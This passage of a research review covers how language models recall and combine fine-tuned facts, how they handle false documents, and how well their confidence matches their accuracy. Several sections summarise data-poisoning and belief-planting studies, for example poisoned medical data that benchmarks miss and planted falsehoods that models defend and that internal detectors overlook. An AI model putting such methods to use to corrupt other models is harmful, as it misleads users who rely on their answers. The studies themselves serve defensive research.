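It matters whether the model learned both facts by fine-tuning. In another version of the experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 invented facts, such as that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned who created Scala in pretraining. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly if it had always combined the facts it could recall. It answered about 20% correctly. Models can therefore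 combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, but this one did so less than a third as often as its recall allowed.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with the name that links the two facts. While training on the marriage, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. To find the birthplace, it has to start another lookup from Hay, and its internal representation of Hay may suit only one of these roles. Two later studies that intervened inside models support this explanation.

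Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models of up to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts they hadn't known. The models could repeat at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. A model processes text through a series of layers. When the researchers copied the model's representation of a question's starting item from one layer to another, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. The researchers used whichever layers worked best, so this is an upper limit, but copying added no information, so the models already had what they needed for those answers and weren't using it.

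Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models on new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models then correctly answered about 30% of questions that chained the new fact to another, such as who the head of state of that person's country was. They answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with the original facts from pretraining. Shi then adjusted the training so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person produced nearly the same internal state as the word "Japan" does when the model reads it. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, without any training on chained questions.

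This is good evidence that the models could already chain facts, and that ordinary fine-tuning stored the new ones in a form that was hard to chain. It also means that experiments with fine-tuned facts understate what models can do with facts from pretraining. Greenblatt's two-step questions used only facts from pretraining.

A written trace avoids the difficulty because the model can then read "Hay" from its context. However, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that although models could combine two premises in the prompt, they tended to guess when the prompt also contained distracting premises, as a long pasted report does.

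### When a trained fact won't come out

Reversal and chaining both require some inference, but Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a model can fail to recall a trained fact even when the question requires none. They trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. One copy's training data gave each fact only as a plain statement. The other's also gave it as a question, a line of dialogue, an instruction and a label followed by a colon. Both copies were then trained on the same plain statements about new capitals. The table shows how often each copy completed various prompts with the right capital.

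| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The top row shows that the copies learned the new facts equally well. They differed in which prompts could elicit those facts, a difference they had acquired before they were trained on the new facts. Training four times as long on the new facts did not change the 0.0% result.

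The earlier facts didn't have to be true. When the earlier training gave every country another country's capital, the model still answered 64% of the prompts in the "- Capital of X:" form correctly for the new facts. When the earlier training used currencies instead of capitals, it answered 90% correctly. The model had carried over a way of responding to that kind of prompt, though the last two rows of the table show that this didn't carry over to every kind.

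Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal state just before the answer. When they replaced that state with one from a prompt ending in "is", accuracy on the "- Capital of X:" form rose from 0% to 96.3%. The replacement state could come from a question about a different country, so it didn't supply the answer itself.

The main experiment used a model with only 410 million weights. A larger, more recent model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 60% of those prompts correctly without any earlier training on the five forms. A modern chatbot has been trained on so many ways of asking questions that a colon is unlikely to make it fail. The result is more useful for explaining why a model can fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another.

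Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found something similar in tiny models trained from scratch. The models learned facts from sequences that imitated encyclopedia entries, but failed to complete a bare list such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece". Training the models on such lists for half of the subjects fixed the problem for the other half too.

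### Which facts a model can build on

A model may recall two kinds of fact equally well but be able to build on only one. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call facts active if the model can use them to learn new things and inert if it can only repeat them.

Their test started with facts a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, so Europe might be "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on statements linking Paris and other places to their animals, without mentioning continents, and asked it about places that weren't in those statements. A model that used what it had learned about geography would answer "crab" for Munich.

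The researchers did this for 70 kinds of fact and 11 models. The best predictor of success was how easily a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state for "Munich" could identify the continent before any fine-tuning. Within each model, this measure had a correlation with success of 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for the model's accuracy at recalling the continent was only 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after the researchers allowed for the first measure.

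Mehri and Schütze measured how readable the facts were but didn't vary it, so the correlation doesn't prove that readability causes the success. Their task also involves learning something new rather than answering a user's question. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a high score on a closed-book test can reason equally well from every fact it got right.

### Flexibility, truth and pretraining

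In all the experiments with invented facts, such as those about femps and glons, an answer is right if it agrees with the documents. A model would reverse a false statement in its context just as readily as a true one, so the advantage of context in these experiments is only in how well models use information. Testing whether a model accepts false information requires experiments that plant it.

It is harder to tell how closely fine-tuning resembles pretraining. Fine-tuning on a few hundred documents gives a model one small, repetitive source for each fact. In pretraining, the same fact may appear in news reports, quizzes and biographies, stated in both directions and beside many related facts. Shi's comparison suggests that this difference matters for chaining.

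But training from scratch doesn't remove the reversal problem. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small models on 20,000 facts about invented entities and included the reverse of all but 200. The models scored close to zero on the missing reversals. The models solved these reversals when the researchers put the original document back into the context, along with some irrelevant documents.

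That worked because some of the training documents stated a fact and its reverse together. Without such documents, models that had the right text in context still answered only about 12% of the reversals. A model has to learn to use its context flexibly, which may be why the smaller Gemini model gained less from the context.

For plain recall, *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models whose pretraining text is public, with and without a passage from that text containing the answer. Every model was more accurate with the passage, even though the passage had been available in pretraining. The relative gain shrank as the models got larger and remembered more. No one has yet shown how far context's advantage in reversing and chaining facts shrinks too. The strongest models in these comparisons, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, date from 2024.

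## Experiments that plant false information

Researchers test how a model responds to false information by either adding false statements to its training text or giving it an altered document about something it learned in training.

### False statements in the training text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false information made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8% on prompts meant to elicit them, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

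That rise is modest, and it was measured on prompts chosen to elicit a model's worst answers. The unchanged benchmark scores are more troubling, because a developer relying on them would not have noticed the problem. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the unsafe answers, and roughly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. Such a filter can only check answers against facts already recorded outside the model.

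Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured how far a planted falsehood spreads beyond the question it answers. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matching copy of each on the same statements with the true capitals. When tested with simple sentences about capitals, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time.

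The models then played a guessing game. Each round had eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the city that best fitted the answers. The rule could tolerate one wrong answer. It chose the false capital in only 3% to 21% of rounds, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with the truthfully trained copies.

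The rule hides some errors, and a model trained on a fact in one wording often fails to recall it in another, as Jang and colleagues found with capitals. The models had probably seen the true capitals in many wordings during pretraining, but the false ones only as plain statements. The results therefore don't show that the models knew the planted information was false.

The game also exposed damage that direct questions missed. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, although its answers led to the false capital only 10 percentage points more often. Most of the extra errors led to other cities, since a mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can point to neither. With half as much false training, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases produced 26 of the 63 rounds that switched from the true capital to the false one.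 Later training on the true facts restored the direct answers but not the decisions in the game.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on a set of texts, less than 2% of which came from the false posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

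After training on the misleading posts, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. These counts are small and varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12. But models could assert the arrests without giving the figure of 183. When the researchers kept the misleading wording but put the correct figure of 24 in the posts, models still asserted the arrests, which a check of the numbers alone would have missed.

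### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models could be persuaded to reject false claims planted by fine-tuning. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a large and varied set of generated documents that supported it. Some claims were conceivable, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022, while others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

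The models generally applied the false information they had learned in tasks that involved it only indirectly, except when it was blatantly false. For example, the researchers taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then had it write code for a smart oven. Telling models that their recent training had included something false, and that they should answer from first principles, lowered their agreement with the false claims only slightly. In a four-turn debate against Claude Sonnet 4, the models mostly kept to the false claim and often defended it with details from their training documents.

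For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put the same claims into the context of the original model, using the most convincing of 20 sets of instructions. The model applied the claims in related tasks much as the fine-tuned models did, but often abandoned them when challenged. A likely reason is that its weights, unlike those of the fine-tuned models, had not been changed, so it could still recall the true fact when someone questioned the false one.

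Plausibility made a large difference. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a passage. The golf claim conflicted with much less of the model's other knowledge.

The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions with other facts. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference. In one trace, the model noted that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Once the model had taken a position in a trace, true or false, it rarely changed it. Any reasoned claim that rests on a recalled premise has this weakness, but here the model also had evidence against the premise in its context.

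The researchers also could not always detect false facts from a model's internal state. They planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained a detector on its internal state. The detector picked out most of the false facts but did worst on the most believable ones. It missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

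These experiments are harsher than ordinary pretraining in one respect, because every document about the topic supported the false claim, whereas misinformation on the web usually competes with accurate accounts. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when sources conflict, models adopt the claim that appears more often or comes from sources that look more trustworthy. A widely repeated myth would have the advantage of frequency, as would a local falsehood that nobody had corrected.

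### Facts that have changed since training

A model can also recall something false when its training text was accurate. An article naming a country's prime minister may be correct when the developer collects it and out of date by the time someone uses the model.

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy varied with the date of the supporting sources, using questions built from recent Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024. Without documents, it correctly answered 48% of the questions with sources from 2024 and 30% of those with sources from 2025. Sources published in 2025 can report older facts, which may explain some of the correct answers in the second group. With retrieved documents, the gap disappeared, with scores of 81% and 84%.

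Models sometimes decline to answer a question because it concerns events after their training. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the original Llama model declined half the questions about such events for this reason. After fine-tuning on false accounts of the events, it declined only 20%.

A fact that has changed is a harder case than a new one because the model has already learned an old answer. Augenstein describes DynamicQA, a dataset of facts that never change, change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact could change was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a supplied document would fail to persuade the model, and a better predictor than how well known the fact was. Documents were therefore less persuasive for the facts on which a current document is most useful. This is surprising because training text that contains several versions of a fact should leave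 a model less sure of any of them, and less sure models usually follow documents more readily.

### Documents that contradict correct knowledge

The main early evidence for that last pattern comes from *ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and recorded how six models answered without help. They then gave each model a relevant document, sometimes with the answer altered. The table covers the cases in which either the model's unaided answer or the document was right, but not both.

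| Model | Followed a wrong document over its own right answer | Followed a right document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

The paper's often-quoted finding that models override correct knowledge "over 60% of the time" holds only for the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus followed wrong documents half as often as GPT-4o and used correct ones just as well, so a model can resist false documents without ignoring true ones.

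The models accepted small alterations to a document more often than large ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg when an altered document gave that figure, but it sensibly rejected 300 mg and went back to 20 mg, which was also wrong.

Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, using the probability it gave its own answer before seeing the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of the model following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The change is in the right direction but small, and a confident model could still follow a false document.

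The researchers also tested a simple correction. They ranked the model's confidence in its answer without the document against its other answers without documents, and did the same for its answer with the document. If the answer without the document ranked higher, they kept it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but it also increased how often the model's own wrong answer was kept when the document was correct, from 2% of cases to 8.5%.

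The researchers filled the test with false documents, so none of these figures estimates how often a chatbot repeats errors from the web. The prompt also told the models to use the supplied text to answer, so some of what looks like gullibility is the models following that instruction. When the researchers invited a model to use its own judgement, it followed the documents less.

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) used GRACE, a test that keeps the question fixed and changes only the supplied facts. The context is a small network of facts from the database Wikidata. One version contains the right answer, another is missing a crucial link, a third contains a wrong answer, and a fourth contains both answers.

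One experiment used questions that two models could answer correctly from memory. When the models were given false facts and allowed to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B answered only 8% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 12%. But Llama gave a wrong answer only 20% of the time and mostly abstained. So a false document can stop a model from giving the correct answer without making it adopt the false one.

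When the researchers had the models write down what they recalled about the supplied facts before answering, Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 8% to 67% and Llama's from 12% to 32%. The models had stored the information but rarely used it unless prompted to write it out.

### Unhelpful, redundant and fictitious documents

A document that lacks the answer causes fewer wrong answers than one with a planted error. In the IRB experiments, each model received a search tool's five highest-ranked documents. When these included all the relevant sources, GPT-5 answered 83% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly. When any were missing, it answered 55% correctly, but its wrong answers rose only to 18% because it abstained on most of the questions it did not get right. The share of wrong answers from GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, rose from 22% to 31%.

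Do and colleagues then looked only at questions that each model could answer without documents. When the search failed, GPT-5 still answered 88% of these correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 69%. These figures probably overstate how well the models do without useful sources, because many of the "failed" searches seem to have turned up useful material. Models got 40% to 54% of questions right even when they had neither known the answer nor received all the right sources.

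Even redundant documents did some harm. When the models already knew the answer and the search succeeded, they got 89% to 97% right, not the nearly 100% one might expect. Each model answered only once, so variation between attempts could explain part of the shortfall. With more documents, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini gave more right answers and more wrong ones, because they abstained less often.

The researchers also put errors into the questions, such as a wrong country or date, and gave models credit for pointing out the false premise. When given documents, GPT-5 did so for about half of these questions and GPT-4.1 for 3%. An accurate source in the context is of limited help if a model accepts the user's false assumption.

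*MemoReason* tested a milder conflict, between a model's memory and openly invented details. It used introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones. Some questions required no reasoning because the answer was in the text. When the replacements changed that answer, all nine models scored 1.9 to 9.3 points lower than on the original, and the drop was statistically significant for six of them.

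At most 1% of those errors repeated the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to help models read a text correctly, apart from any help they give in recalling answers. Training a model to reason did not remove the effect. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B was 15 points more accurate than the ordinary version on real documents and 13 points more accurate on fictitious ones.

The researchers also tried replacing only some of the details. Accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Models therefore handled a mixture of true and false details worse than pure fiction, and misleading documents outside the laboratory are usually mixtures.

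### Which source to believe

Suppose a document and a model disagree. How often the document deserves to win depends on how reliable each of them is. Pham Van and Tran write this as an application of Bayes' rule, which here takes the form:

odds that the document is right rather than the model = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The prior odds come from how often the document is right, and how often the model is, when the two disagree. The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the available signs are if the document is right than if the model is right.

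For example, if a collection's documents are right 95% of the time and a model is right 80% of the time, they will disagree on 24 of every 100 questions, assuming their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match. The document will be right on 19 of these, the model on 4 and neither on 1. If the documents are right only 70% of the time and the model 90%, they will disagree on 37 questions, with the model right on 27 and the document on 7. Always following the document would therefore give the right answer in most disagreements in the first collection, but the wrong answer in most disagreements in the second.

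More generally, let π be the share of documents that are right. If a method scores S(1) when they are all right and S(0) when they are all wrong, its average score is:

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

This is a straight line, so a method tuned for reliable documents can't also be the best for unreliable ones unless it accounts for π. Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen existing methods, and none did well with both.

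One of them, AdaCAD, gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's prediction. With correct documents, it scored highest. With wrong documents, it gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions that Llama could answer from memory, compared with 20% for Llama without the method. The size of the disagreement between the document and the model can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. In these tests, it was almost exactly the same whether or not the model's own answer was right.

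Their own system combines the model's written recollections, an estimate of how reliable each one is, and a value of π supplied by the user. With Qwen, its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 45, compared with 29 for the best existing method. It gave no improvement where the model lacked the knowledge. It also needs a good estimate of π, which few people who paste a document into a chatbot could provide.

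When a model takes a false claim from a document, users can inspect the document. Pham Van and Tran describe a case from May 2024 in which a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because its model had relied on a joke in a forum. Anyone who opened the page could see the problem. If a model has instead learned a false baking temperature in training, users have no such page to check, and questioning the model further may only produce a more detailed defence of the error. Removing a false document also ends its influence on later conversations that would have used it, whereas a false fact in the weights can affect any conversation. Retraining may correct only the answer to a direct question about that fact.

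Even so, a reader often needs a second source to spot the error, and has little reason to look for one when the false document differs only slightly from the truth.

### Training a model to recall less

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to avoid the conflict by building models with very little to recall. Before pretraining, they replaced the names of people, places, organisations and products with tags such as PERSON184, but left numbers and dates unchanged. A model can still learn from this text how biographies are usually written, but not where a particular person was born. For comparison, they trained a matching version of each model on the original text. Names in questions and documents are also replaced with tags before they reach the model, and software restores the names in its answer.

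The table shows the results for a pair of models with 1.7 billion weights. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and LAMA tests simple facts.

| Measure | Original text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no documents: right | 34% | 4% |
| SQuAD, no documents: right | 28% | 2% |
| SQuAD, with the passage: right | 50% | 57% |
| Natural Questions, with search results: score | 37 | 47 |
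| Natural Questions, with search results: abstained | 12% | 21% |

The model trained with tags in place of names lost nearly all recall but became better at reading from context. It was also less affected by poor evidence. When the researchers inserted irrelevant or misleading sentences into the context, its accuracy fell from 92% to 83%, while that of an otherwise identical model trained with the names fell from 91% to 79%. Replacing random words at the same rate produced much smaller gains, so the benefit seems to come from removing the names rather than from making training harder.

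Such a model is nearly useless for answering factual questions without documents, and Cohen and colleagues concede that an ordinary model may do better when a search fails completely. The method also depends on name-finding software, which missed 10% to 13% of the names in the training text. When the researchers left the real names in when the model answered questions, accuracy on a fact-checking test fell from 94% to 90%.

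A bigger reservation is that the experiments were small. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what the K2 Team used, and the researchers had to fine-tune every model separately for each test. An ordinary model trained on trillions of tokens reads much better than either twin, and nobody has shown that removing names would still help with that much training data.

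Further training on tagged text may improve a model's answers from documents while keeping most of its recall. Cohen and colleagues took a model trained on ordinary text and trained it further on text with tags. Its average score with documents rose from 43% to 47%, close to the 48% of a model trained on tags from the start, while its score without documents fell only from 34% to 29%. Some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than the tags.

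Suppressing recall also removes a defence against false information. GPT-4o could reject a document that gave a man's birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis" because it had learned roughly what real city names look like. This method replaces place names with tags such as GPE861, so a model that receives only the tag cannot detect the false name.

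## Whether confidence matches accuracy: evidence from repeated sampling

A reader who can't check a claim still benefits from knowing how likely it is to be wrong. One way to estimate this is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often the answer changes. If it gives a different birthday for the same person each time, the answers are probably guesses. It is less obvious whether answers that come up 70% of the time are right 70% of the time.

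### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets four right, then gives five with 60% confidence and gets two right. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model's points all fall on the diagonal. This model was right 80% of the time at 90% confidence and 40% of the time at 60% confidence. Both points fall below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean it is underconfident.

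Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal. After sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For these ten answers, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

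A right answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The average over the ten answers is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks answers:

AUROC = chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

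The table compares this model with two other imaginary ones.

| Ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% (four right), five at 60% (two right) | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Ten at 50% (nine right) | 90% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 10% (one right) | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The second model is accurate but badly calibrated. The third is well calibrated and has the best Brier score, despite its low accuracy. Both have an AUROC of 0.50 because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

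*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration in real models across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

### Asking the same question many times

A model's token probabilities don't translate directly into confidence in an answer, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

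Sampling confidence avoids this problem. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, with each token drawn at random according to its probability, and group the answers by meaning. The largest group gives the model's answer, and that group's share of all the answers is the model's sampling confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its sampling confidence is 70%.

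A forerunner of this measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used to find unreliable answers. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, and then calculated:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is one group's share of the answers. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. For the Paris example it is 0.80, using natural logarithms. If all 15 other replies had meant Rome, it would have been 0.61, although sampling confidence would still have been 70%. Semantic entropy can rank answers by risk, but it can't be compared directly with accuracy because it isn't a probability.

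Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across six models and five sets of questions, with ten answers to each question. Entropy calculated without this grouping scored 0.69. The grouping was sometimes wrong. For example, one model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, and the method treated these as conflicting.

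Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to long answers. They took 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The number of samples limits how low sampling confidence can go. If a model guesses evenly among 365 birthdays, the most common date in 50 answers will usually appear twice. Its sampling confidence is then 4%, although it has only a 0.3% chance of being right. With two answers, as in the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, sampling confidence can only be 50% or 100%.

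### Why pretraining produces calibration

The most thorough test of sampling confidence is in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025). It covers more than 650 evaluations of base models and assistants. The models have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights and come mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

The researchers used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). They asked for answers as a single word or phrase, or as a full sentence. For mathematics, they also tested a third style, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Every prompt included five worked examples in the required style. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured calibration with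 a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

Nearly all base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered directly. Answering in a word or a sentence made little difference. Models with under a billion weights were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. A small model can therefore be wrong about most obscure facts and still have suitably low confidence in its answers.

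That is surprising, because nobody trained these models to report or even calculate their confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts with the penalty used in pretraining, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that, whenever a model has 70% sampling confidence, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Ignoring the wording and the choice among the other answers, its average penalty is:

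−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model scaled down the probabilities of every wording of its top answer until they added up to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should already have made such an easy correction, by reasoning similar to OpenAI's argument about calibration to the training text. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would reduce its penalty.

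The correction is simple only if the model can predict its own answers. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it may have to start by changing the probability of an opening word such as "It's" or "The". To do that correctly, it needs some internal estimate of how likely each opening is to lead to "Paris". This requires predicting how its own answers are likely to be distributed, but not which answer is right.

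Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained each model a little further to produce, directly from the question, the same mix of final answers it normally gave. When a model learned this well, its original answers were well calibrated. The models were worst at predicting the answers they reached after written reasoning, and those answers were also badly calibrated.

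This supports the explanation, but part of the explanation is still conjecture. The researchers have proved the link between calibration and the training penalty, but they have only partial arguments that real pretraining makes every easy correction. They also assume that the questions resemble the training text. Common misconceptions may violate that assumption, because a model can learn to repeat them confidently from text written by people who believed them.

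### What preference training does to confidence

Many of the assistants in the Apple study were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which part of post-training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. The base model and a version trained on example answers were reasonably well calibrated. The third version, which also had preference training, was much worse.

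Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The method used here, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this method doesn't train the model to match each answer's probability to its chance of being right, and can keep raising the preferred answer's probability.

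Rewarding right answers creates a similar problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. A model that gives them in those proportions will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time, so training favours always giving that answer. The model's sampling confidence in the first answer then rises from 60% to 100%, although the answer is no more likely to be true.

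*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that reward training can leave a model with most of its probability on one output. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe models that are severely overconfident in wrong answers after training on problems with checkable solutions. They also report a method that trains accuracy and calibration separately, which avoids much of this overconfidence without reducing accuracy.

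*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many assistants put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice tests, so their confidence was almost the same for every question. Mistral's own assistants were an exception, so the damage isn't inevitable. The overconfident model in the Apple comparison started from a Mistral base model, which suggests that the training recipe probably matters more than the base model.

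The good results for base models are therefore little comfort to someone using a chatbot, which has almost certainly been through post-training.

### Underconfidence after written reasoning

Base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but not when they wrote out their reasoning on the same problems. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, which is also why the calculation is useful.

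The base models became underconfident when they reasoned. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the traces agreed on it. For example, 30 of 50 traces might end in the right answer while the other 20 end in various wrong numbers. Sampling confidence is then 60%, well below the nearly 100% accuracy of the most common answer. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems.

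This kind of miscalibration does little harm to someone who samples 50 answers and takes the most common one, because that answer is more likely to be right than the confidence suggests. Most people ask only once, and in the example, one answer chosen at random has a 60% chance of being right, so sampling confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

Asking a calibrated model once can be less reliable than asking it many times and taking the most common answer. Suppose that for each of many questions, the model gives one answer 70% of the time, another 20% and a third 10%, and that answers are right as often as the model gives them. The most common answer is then right 70% of the time, but a single reply is right only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time.

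### Better answers and a weaker warning

Reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate while making disagreement among repeated answers to the same question a less reliable sign of the remaining errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times, and the questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests.

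With reasoning, the average share of problems that models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. But the remaining wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-weight model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. When Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, matching still increased in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

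The table shows how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8 billion weights, other four sets | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32 billion weights, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32 billion weights, other four sets | 0.893 | 0.830 |

The decline is small, and agreement worked better without reasoning on only three of the five question sets. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, saw a larger effect in gpt-oss-20b. Agreement among its answers was a much weaker signal of accuracy with long reasoning than with short reasoning in mathematics, physics and psychology.

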